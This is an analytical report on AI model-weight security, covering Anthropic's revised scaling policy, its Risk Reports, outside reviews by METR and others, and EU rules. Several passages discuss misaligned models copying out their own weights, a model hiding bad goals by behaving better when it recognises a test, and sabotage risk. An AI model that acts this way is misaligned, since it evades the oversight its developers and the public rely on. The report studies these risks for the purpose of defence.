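Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but only under certain market conditions. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

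Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and its own protection is worse than theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, the company promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic has several close rivals and at least one is careless. They are also hard to trigger for weight security, because a competitor with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them. Anthropic may therefore never have the "strong evidence" it requires. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

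"Highly capable" refers only to the research threshold. If a model crossed only the threshold for novel weapons, neither promise to delay would apply, even if Anthropic were years ahead.

### A broken promise or an honest correction?

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite "broke promises that many people relied upon" when making important decisions. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees, in conversations over several years, had said the policy might change as the company learned more, but not that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies.

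Williams and Freund reply that the commitments were always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. But the first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was probably imminent. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. People who relied on the first version therefore had good reason to think the promise was firm, and more reason than anyone who read the footnotes in 2025.

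The rewrite also lowered the default security standard for future models. Anthropic used to start from a high standard and needed a reason to lower it. It now starts from a lower one and will raise it if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Because evidence about rivals' security is so poor, the lower standard will often stay in place.

Williams and Freund were at first fairly negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk its own models added. They stressed that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place. They worried, among other things, that other developers would copy the weaker commitments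 without the new reporting, and that Anthropic would still be judging its own work.

Williams and Freund convincingly defend dropping a promise to pause alone for as long as it takes to reach SL4, but they don't show that Anthropic had to give up every firm promise on security beyond ASL-3. They suggest minimum staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals. Anthropic could also have promised to meet a specified limit on outbound data by a certain date and have outsiders test it, which would not have required it to stop for years.

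They also argued that a company that blames a collective-action problem should press harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) partly did this in June with its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed that developers show a government agency how they had reduced catastrophic risks, and that the agency have authority to act on the results.

### Goals in place of a standard

Anthropic's security plans are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on. The company says explicitly that these goals are not hard commitments. As of 19 October 2026, it had three main lines of security work.

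The broadest goal, due by 1 July 2027, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that would make the weights and the training process harder to attack. Anthropic explains this goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link. That makes a strong majority an odd target, because a thief will look for the weaknesses that remain. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security because it was building more of its own infrastructure.

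Anthropic also wants to have central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI systems searching them for signs of intruders or misbehaving insiders. This could help it detect a theft sooner.

The third line consists of ambitious research projects, which Anthropic calls "moonshots". One tests what its research would be like under extreme security. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader hardening goal. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

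By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun putting some of the controls it had identified into production. It had not focused on the physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which is easier than isolating research because serving a finished model requires fewer changes and connections.

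The other project checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype on its production systems and added cryptographic signatures to all internal traffic between its models and their users. The signatures have caught one rare and harmless error. They help detect tampering or a swapped model, but they would not stop someone from copying the weights.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its examples of those goals do not include broad hardening, which is due several months later. A model that needs SL4 could therefore arrive before Anthropic finishes its hardening programme, which does not include a commitment to reach SL4.

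The security goals also lack a clear test of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find ways around its product safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. An equivalent test for weight security would be to have a team of expert attackers try to steal a model, and to publish the result.

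### Ten controls and an admission

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, describes ten notable weight-security controls in an appendix. The company had already reported several of them for Claude Opus 4.

| Control | How it hinders a thief |
|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice |
| Approval by a second employee | One compromised account is not enough |
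| Software allowlisting | Unapproved programs cannot run on employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Fake login pages are less useful |
| Device authorisation | Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Nobody can save weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter |
| Hourly re-authentication | A stolen privileged login soon expires |
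| Network segmentation | Breaking into a less sensitive system does not lead straight to the weights |
| Central monitoring | Automated checks flag unusual activity |
| Restrictions on network location | Valid credentials do not work from unapproved places |

Several of these controls combine to limit the use of stolen credentials. A gang that copies an engineer's login token would have to use it within the hour and from an approved network. A state with a chain of unknown flaws might break the software that enforces these rules, and several controls could then fail at once.

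Anthropic excluded such attackers and sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is more candid than its 2025 explanation for leaving out states, which was in effect that it did not need to stop them.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary by a security blogger, the report's appendix on model weights has the same ten controls as February's. Sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack chains are still out of scope, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop them.

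Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get worse. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, which also helps attackers. And as the company makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through the product, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The August appendix is less specific about where information is missing. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction at one of the ten controls, the second employee's approval. In August it withheld caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Withholding the caveats may be sensible, since a caveat could point a thief to a weakness. But a control with a large exception may offer little protection, and readers can't tell which controls have one.

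### From a pass mark to a risk rating

Anthropic now rates the risk that remains from each threat after all its safeguards, instead of making a separate finding on security. In February, it rated the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", counting weight security among the safeguards.

Security played little part in the February summary's assessment of the two threats for which Anthropic recommends SL4. For novel weapons, the only safeguard it lists is continued monitoring of the model's abilities, and for automated research it adds checks for dangerous goals. The ratings of "low" and "very low" rested mainly on the judgment that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough. That is reasonable while it remains true, because a thief can't gain an ability from a model that lacks it. But once a model crosses the threshold, the rating will have to rest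 on defences that take years to build.

This is more pressing because of Model 2, a model covered in the August report that Anthropic used internally and had no plans to release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had made available to customers. Outsiders cannot misuse Model 2 through a product, so their main way to obtain it is theft. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

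In its chapter on misaligned models, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions, alongside restricted test environments and code review.

Two risk ratings rose in August, for misaligned models and for known weapons, though neither went above "low". They rose because of a model's behaviour in an outside test and a fault in the product safeguards. Anthropic's more pessimistic view of weight theft did not by itself raise a rating, and a rating of "low" doesn't show how much of the risk comes from theft.

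The policy partly replaces the old finding with a disclosure requirement. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. If a model crossed the research threshold while the company was well short of SL4, Anthropic would have to disclose this but could still continue. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw it as an advantage that a Risk Report is not a blocking step.

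### Could weak security still stop a launch?

Under version 3.4, the answer depends on the threshold and on Anthropic's competitors.

| Security shortfall | Would the policy stop the launch? |
|---|---|
| Security falls below ASL-3 for a model that could help novices make known weapons | Anthropic would be breaking a commitment, but the policy does not specify a pause |
| Security falls short of SL4 for a model that could help make novel weapons | No, if the ASL-3 protections are in place |
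| Security falls short of SL4 for a model that automates research, and a close rival is careless | No, though the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| The same model, with Anthropic clearly ahead | Yes, until Anthropic can argue strongly that the risk is contained or loses its lead |
| The same model, with all relevant rivals well protected | Yes, until Anthropic at least matches their overall reduction in risk |

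In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. thezvi expects such choices to matter more than the written thresholds, and predicts that a frontier company will change or avoid a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and will be cautious with a model that seems dangerous even if it has crossed none. thezvi still wants companies to honour their thresholds, because people under pressure to launch are good at finding reasons why a rule should not apply.

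Anthropic imposed a voluntary delay on 30 November 2026, but news reports disagree about whether it applied to training or release. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a delay in release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. CyberScoop reported that the aim was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which may have more to do with what models do than with theft of their weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

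Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Version 2.2 required Anthropic to hold back a model that needed state-level security. Version 3.4 leaves that decision to the company unless it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are well protected.

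## What have outside reviewers found?

Outsiders have published detailed criticism of Anthropic's claims about what its models can do and how they behave. They have published far less about how hard anyone's models are to steal, largely because of what each kind of reviewer gets to see.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer is asked | What the public usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
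| Certification auditor | Policies, records and samples from an agreed set of systems | Does the company have suitable controls and follow them? | News that the company passed |
| Paid penetration tester | Live systems, within agreed limits | Can this team get in, and how? | News that a test took place |
| Reviewer of an unredacted risk report | The full report, and sometimes internal data and staff | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | A written review |
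| Rater using public documents | What anyone can read, plus companies' answers to a survey | How good do the company's policies and results look? | Grades and reasons |

A penetration test comes closest to measuring resistance to theft, but companies rarely publish the results.

### What certificates test

Auditors have examined parts of Anthropic's security programme under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and OpenAI aligns its controls with the same standards. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether controls largely chosen by the company meet general criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

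ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing a security programme. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks and chooses controls to address them. It must also explain why it has left out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. An accredited body checks the programme and returns every year, and the certificate lasts for three years.

Suppose a company requires a second employee to approve all access to its weights. A SOC 2 auditor might pick 25 cases of access from the past six months and look for the second approval in each. If a fraction f of all approvals is missing, the chance that the auditor finds nothing wrong is

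(1 − f)²⁵, or about 7% if f is 10% and about 47% if f is 3%.

The method is good at finding a rule that staff often ignore, but poor at finding a rare exception. An auditor can reasonably accept a few exceptions, even though a thief needs only one to steal the weights. For example, if one server in a thousand holds a forgotten copy of the weights, a random sample of 25 servers has a 2.5% chance of including it. If that server is missing from the company's inventory, the chance is zero.

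Neither standard specifies which attackers a company must defend against. One company could base its ISO 27001 risk assessment on petty criminals and another on foreign intelligence services, and both could earn the certificate. Even if a company named RAND's OC3 attackers in its assessment, the auditor would check that it had planned for them and carried out the plan, but not whether ten professionals with $1 million could still get in. The audits are useful evidence that controls exist and mostly work, but a company needs other evidence that the controls are sufficient.

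### What paid attackers can add

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to work with a diverse range of outside testers and to simulate sophisticated attacks, including theft by insiders and tampering with the software it buys. Seven months later, it changed its ASL-3 Security Standard to no longer cover attacks by employees with access to the weights. Testing its defenses against such an employee would therefore reveal more about whether Anthropic meets RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, than about whether it meets its own standard.

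A test's result is almost impossible to interpret without the terms of the test. A report that testers did not reach the weights would be much stronger evidence if they had spent three months inside the network with a working employee account than if they had spent two weeks attacking from the internet, with the offices and the cloud provider off limits.

Companies pay their testers, as they do their auditors, but testers have a milder conflict of interest because they are paid to find flaws. The company can still influence the result by choosing what they may attack. Anthropic said it had to balance transparency with protecting sensitive security details. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold how long the testers had or what was off limits.

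### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to non-public material. For its pilot review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and interviewed key employees.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that led to a catastrophe. From 11 February, METR's reviewers had the unredacted report and discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. They also received a draft of the internal critique and asked for more information on over two dozen points. Two weeks later, they sent Anthropic a draft of their review.

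METR rated 15 of Anthropic's claims on the clarity of the evidence, the strength of the reasoning and whether it agreed with the claim. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight claims, but agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise an artificial test and behave better during it.

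METR also objected to Anthropic's evidence that the model's abilities were limited. The report relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

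METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A lack of known incidents would be much less reassuring about theft, since a thief would have good reason to keep a stolen copy secret.

The review considered weight security only as a barrier to the model copying itself out. One of the eight routes to harm was that Opus 4.6 might do this and operate independently, and METR agreed that this route added little risk. Anthropic had argued that the weights were protected against some insiders and that the model would not get more access than a single insider without further safeguards. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that Claude probably has far more places to look for exploitable flaws than any one employee. It dropped this minor objection after Anthropic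 revised the report. METR did not report testing the protections, and it did not assess whether a gang or a disloyal employee could get past them.

The review shows why private access would help outside reviewers judge security. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR learned privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those environments, which largely reassured METR. A security reviewer would need similar information, such as the share of servers that the company's monitoring does not cover.

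### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

METR next reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The argument also did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it.

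METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A security reviewer would find it harder to make up for a weak report this way, because outsiders can test a public model but cannot legally try to steal its weights without the company's permission.

METR's review did not assess weight security. Anthropic described its controls on the weights in an appendix, outside the section that METR reviewed.

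Anthropic's August Risk Report brought weight security slightly closer to METR's work by including a passage on it, less than a page long, in the section about misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. With that evidence, a reviewer can judge whether the argument about weight security makes sense, but not whether the controls work.

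Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

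This finding is about what the models can do, but it also bears on how secure their weights need to be. METR may have been referring to the research threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that cross that threshold but has not committed to reaching it. If so, the weights may already need much stronger protection, though METR's review does not show whether they have it.

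### SecureBio and the biological risk reviews

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has also reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites SecureBio's report as describing how an outside assessment could work. The assessor would see all the non-public data behind the company's decision, get answers to follow-up questions and then publish a conclusion.

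That description does not show that SecureBio examined weight security. A reviewer could have all of Anthropic's data on what a model knows about pathogens and still learn nothing about who could steal the model. But Anthropic counts weight security among the safeguards that keep the risk from known biological weapons low, so a complete review of that risk would have to cover weight security. A biosecurity organisation would probably need help from a network security specialist to do that.

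The Mythos 5.1 review relied on public documents. Its reviewers agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. They criticised Anthropic for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and for disclosing no outside assessment of these risks before launch.

They also found a possible flaw in one of the automated tests. Anthropic had compared people who spent two to three hours on a biological design task with a model that could use one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources, so the model might have done better with more tokens. They could criticize the test because Anthropic had published its conditions. Outsiders cannot similarly calculate how long it would take to steal the weights, because Anthropic has not published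 the size of its models or its limit on outbound data.

### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. The institute assigned seven independent experts to areas that matched their expertise, let them choose how to weight the indicators, and averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

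None of the 37 indicators measures weight security. The institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks. This is a poor substitute, since a company can test thoroughly whether its model could help hackers and still leave a copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

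The closest thing to a security score is part of the grade for safety frameworks. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades draw on indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published frameworks. One of the four indicators covers risk treatment, which includes containment, safeguards on the product and positive evidence of safety. Weight security would fall under containment. If the experts weighted everything evenly, containment's share of the overall grade would be about

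1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/72, or 1.4%.

Going from the worst to the best possible containment would then change a company's overall score by only about 0.06 points. The experts could have counted containment more heavily, but a good overall grade is almost no evidence of how well a company protects its model weights.

In summarizing the experts' reasons, the institute mentions security levels only for Google DeepMind, which it credits with soundly mapping risks to RAND's levels. The credit seems fair, but it is for a published table of recommendations, not for any level Google has reached. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it is hard to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little.

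One criticism in the index is that Anthropic has "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The phrase "minimal external footprint" seems too harsh, given METR's reviews earlier in the year. It is more accurate for weight security, where Anthropic has mentioned outside tests and audits but published almost nothing about their results.

SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. It rates published frameworks, so a company could improve its rating by writing a better security policy without changing its defences. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates companies' broader efforts to prevent catastrophes, but it was last updated in September 2025. Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its policy and OpenAI has introduced new controls for Astra, so AI Lab Watch's assessments are a poor guide to either company's security.

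Companies had little opportunity to respond about weight security through the index. The questions in the institute's survey fall under four headings: whistleblowing, external testing before deployment, internal deployments, and general safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai completed the survey, and the other four companies did not.

### Estimates of the level companies have reached

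Any claim about which RAND security level a company has reached is an estimate. If Anthropic was right in August 2026 that no frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders, then none had fully reached SL3, which covers such insiders, let alone SL4.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's security would be between SL2 and SL3 if its controls work as intended. The company aims to stop criminal groups, which goes beyond SL2, but does not claim to stop a trusted employee. This is an inference from the company's own description, and a test could show the true level is lower.

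Anthropic's statement about the whole industry deserves less confidence than its statement about itself. The company knows its own defences well but has limited knowledge of its rivals', and its weakness looks less embarrassing if they share it. On the other hand, it had little to gain by admitting the weakness.

Other published claims are even harder to convert into a RAND security level. xAI's claim about a "motivated non-state actor" could correspond to anything from SL1 to SL3. Knowing a company's controls would not be enough to determine its level, because RAND's own experts disagreed about what the SL3 controls could stop.

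### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much.

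The first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about the model, so METR's view that the models had plausibly crossed a threshold does not trigger a mandatory review. Anthropic can still invite a review, as it did in that case. The Trust can demand one whether or not the conditions hold, but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

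When a review is compulsory, at least one outside reviewer must see each section of the report, and Anthropic may withhold only what it has to for legal reasons. Reviewers can publish their concerns about the report and about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. They also assess whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction affects their disagreements with the company.

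The timing of these reviews makes them less useful for a launch decision. Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, and it asks for comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then. If reviewers found a serious weakness in the company's security, they might therefore publish that finding more than a month after the approval. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report.

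The rules for choosing reviewers are also a poor fit for weight security. Reviewers must have significant expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Someone who has spent 20 years testing the security of corporate networks might not qualify, even though an expert on deceptive models would. Anthropic can divide a report among reviewers with different specialities, so it could solve this by accepting security expertise for the security sections.

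The policy's other outside check, the annual review of procedures, does not assess whether the company's security works.

### How much can a company safely publish?

Secrecy keeps thieves from learning where the gaps are, but it also spares companies embarrassment, so a reader cannot tell which reason explains a particular omission.

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People can then study the design openly and find its flaws. The same principle supports publishing a company's general security design, since a defence that works only while it is secret is weak. It does not extend to the temporary gaps that a large company always has, because these are more like keys than like the design of a cipher.

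The table gives a rough judgment of what different facts would be worth to each side.

| Information | Value to the public | Value to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers that testers imitated, and how long they had | High | Low |
| Whether testers reached the weights, published after repairs | High | Low to moderate |
| The exact limit on outbound data | Moderate | Moderate |
| Current exceptions to controls, and where they are | High | High |

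The second row carries some risk. If one company admits that testers stole its weights, thieves may try that company first, even after it has fixed the flaw. Customers may also leave for a rival that has published nothing and may have worse security. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for others to publish first, which is an argument for a common rule.

METR's review of the sabotage report offers a partial solution. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read them all and concluded that publishing them would somewhat harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding, although it thought part of one passage could have been published safely. A reader who trusts METR can conclude that the redactions did not conceal a major problem. A security specialist could review the caveats on weight-security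 controls that Anthropic withheld in August in the same way.

### Ways to check what has to stay secret

The main proposals differ in who sees the evidence and what the public learns.

| Remedy | Who sees the evidence | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with government clearance | Vetted experts, who may also know classified attack methods | Possibly only that a review took place | The public has to trust both the company and the government |
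| Private evidence and published conclusions | An independent organisation | A reasoned judgment | Readers cannot check the evidence themselves |
| A test with pass criteria set in advance | Testers and a referee | Whether the company passed a known test | The result covers only the attacks that the testers tried |

Cleared reviewers are most useful at SL4 and above, where private testers cannot imitate the attacker well. Nevo's proposal for US agencies to attack AI companies every quarter is an example of such a review. But an agency may be unable to explain its conclusion without revealing its methods. The government may also be a customer of the company it is reviewing, or want access to the weights itself.

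Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to publish conclusions based on evidence that Anthropic cannot safely release.

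This could work well for weight security. A reviewer could learn a model's size, the limit on outbound data and how long Anthropic needs to stop a theft, then publish only whether copying the weights would take longer than stopping the thief. That conclusion would not reveal the model's size, which Anthropic's policy treats as confidential. The reviewer would need security expertise, but Anthropic's policy and its October announcement both emphasise expertise in evaluating models. Giving reviewers extensive access also gives thieves more accounts to target, but reviewers can limit that risk by working without access to the weights.

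The public also needs to know how much control the company has over what reviewers publish. Anthropic could veto both METR's sabotage review in March and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it vetoed neither. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms are better because readers can tell when an omission matters.

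For the August report, Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the company's assessment of misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code, The Next Web reported. A model can search far more material than a visiting expert, so it might be good at finding forgotten copies of the weights. But it is not independent of the company that trained it, and a misaligned model might itself try to escape. Its review could suggest places for a human reviewer to look, but it should not replace human review.

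A test with pass criteria set in advance requires the least trust in anyone's judgment. For SL3, the criteria could come from RAND's description of OC3, which is ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months. The company could store a dummy file the size of its weights under the same controls, so that testers wouldn't have to handle the real weights. The testers would succeed if they copied out the dummy file or showed that they could have copied the real weights from anywhere else. A referee would set the terms and publish the result either way.

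A single pass would be useful but limited evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a team would defeat an adequate system 5% of the time and an inadequate one 60% of the time, and that both kinds of system seem equally likely at first. If the team fails, the probability that the system is adequate rises to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

After failures by three independent teams, it would be about 93%. The promise to publish either way is essential because, if the company could run five tests and publish only the best result, an inadequate system would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of passing at least one.

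The test would still miss some threats. Testers can pose as delivery drivers, but they cannot threaten an engineer's family, and bribing real employees raises legal and ethical problems. A company could also prepare for the test instead of for real thieves, so the referee would need to vary the attack methods while keeping the attackers' resources and the definition of success fixed.

The second and third approaches would work best together. A reviewer with private access could choose realistic terms for the test, check that the dummy file had the same protection as the weights, and confirm that the company had fixed what the testers found. For SL3, a company could arrange all of this without waiting for a government.

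## What do laws and government agreements require?

The European Union and California have laws that require frontier developers to address weight security, and a New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The White House also has a voluntary agreement with six AI companies. None of the four sets a fixed level of protection such as RAND's SL3. Companies still mostly judge for themselves how much security is enough, and the laws require them to disclose that judgment.

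### The European duty

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Their providers must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies the detail.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duty and must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

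A signatory must write a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. But the signatory decides how capable to assume those attackers are. For example, one signatory could cover outsiders and insiders by planning for a lone hacker and a disgruntled clerk, while another plans for a criminal syndicate and a bribed engineer.

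The code's third draft seems to have been stricter. METR wrote a sample framework that called for security of at least RAND's SL3, and METR (2025) later explained that this version followed the third draft. The final code mentions RAND's study only as an example of guidance that a company might compare its defences against.

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard would not have met an SL3 minimum, because it does not cover employees who can access the systems that process weights. Under the code's final text, Anthropic could argue that its standard covers insiders because it covers the rest of its staff. That argument seems weak, since the code's measures include background checks on people who can access unreleased weights.

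### The listed measures

The code lists security measures in an appendix. The table gives those that bear most directly on theft.

| Measure | Threat it addresses |
|---|---|
| Internal registry of every device and location that stores weights | A forgotten copy on a badly protected server |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | An employee or intruder taking a copy |
| Encryption of stored and moving weights, with keys in a secure chip | Theft of a disk or interception of a transfer |
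| Confidential computing, "as appropriate" | An intruder reading the weights while the model runs |
| Access only for the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months | Old permissions that nobody has withdrawn |
| Limits on output through interfaces to the weights | Slow copying over the network |
| Background checks, training and periodic integrity tests of staff | Spies and bribed employees |
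| Isolated environments around models | A model copying itself out |

Unlike Anthropic's 2025 standard, the code treats a model that tries to steal its own weights as an insider threat. Some of the code's measures also go beyond SL3, such as confidential computing, which RAND placed at SL4.

A signatory can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase the measures in as its models become more capable. This flexibility is sensible, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. However, "appropriate" measures are those that are suitable and necessary to meet the signatory's own Security Goal, so a signatory with a modest goal has less to do.

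None of the code's security commitments apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A thief would usually gain little from such a model. But the exemption refers to capabilities in general, and a model that is weaker overall might still be better at virology than the public one.

The code also requires less outside review of security than of capabilities. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model's capabilities unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. They need independent security reviews only if their "internal expertise is inadequate", and a company is unlikely to conclude that about its own security team. The code calls for frequent simulated attacks, but the company's own staff can carry them out.

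### What the regulator sees

Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and those risks include theft. They explain this judgment in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The report must include the Security Goal, every security measure in place, and an explanation of how the measures meet the goal. Signatories must also attach any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. They may redact only what national security law requires them to.

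Anthropic's public account of the Claude Opus 4 launch lacked most of this argument. The public gets a summary at most, while a regulator with the full report can ask why a company thinks its limit on outbound data is low enough, or why its security goal excludes a certain attacker.

A company can submit the report on launch day, and the AI Office does not have to approve it before the launch. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version has to justify the decision to proceed, but it doesn't need the detailed section on security, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the regulator reads how the company protects it. Because the report is due when a model goes on the market, a company may never have to write one for a model that it uses only internally,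 such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. This applies even if nobody has been harmed.

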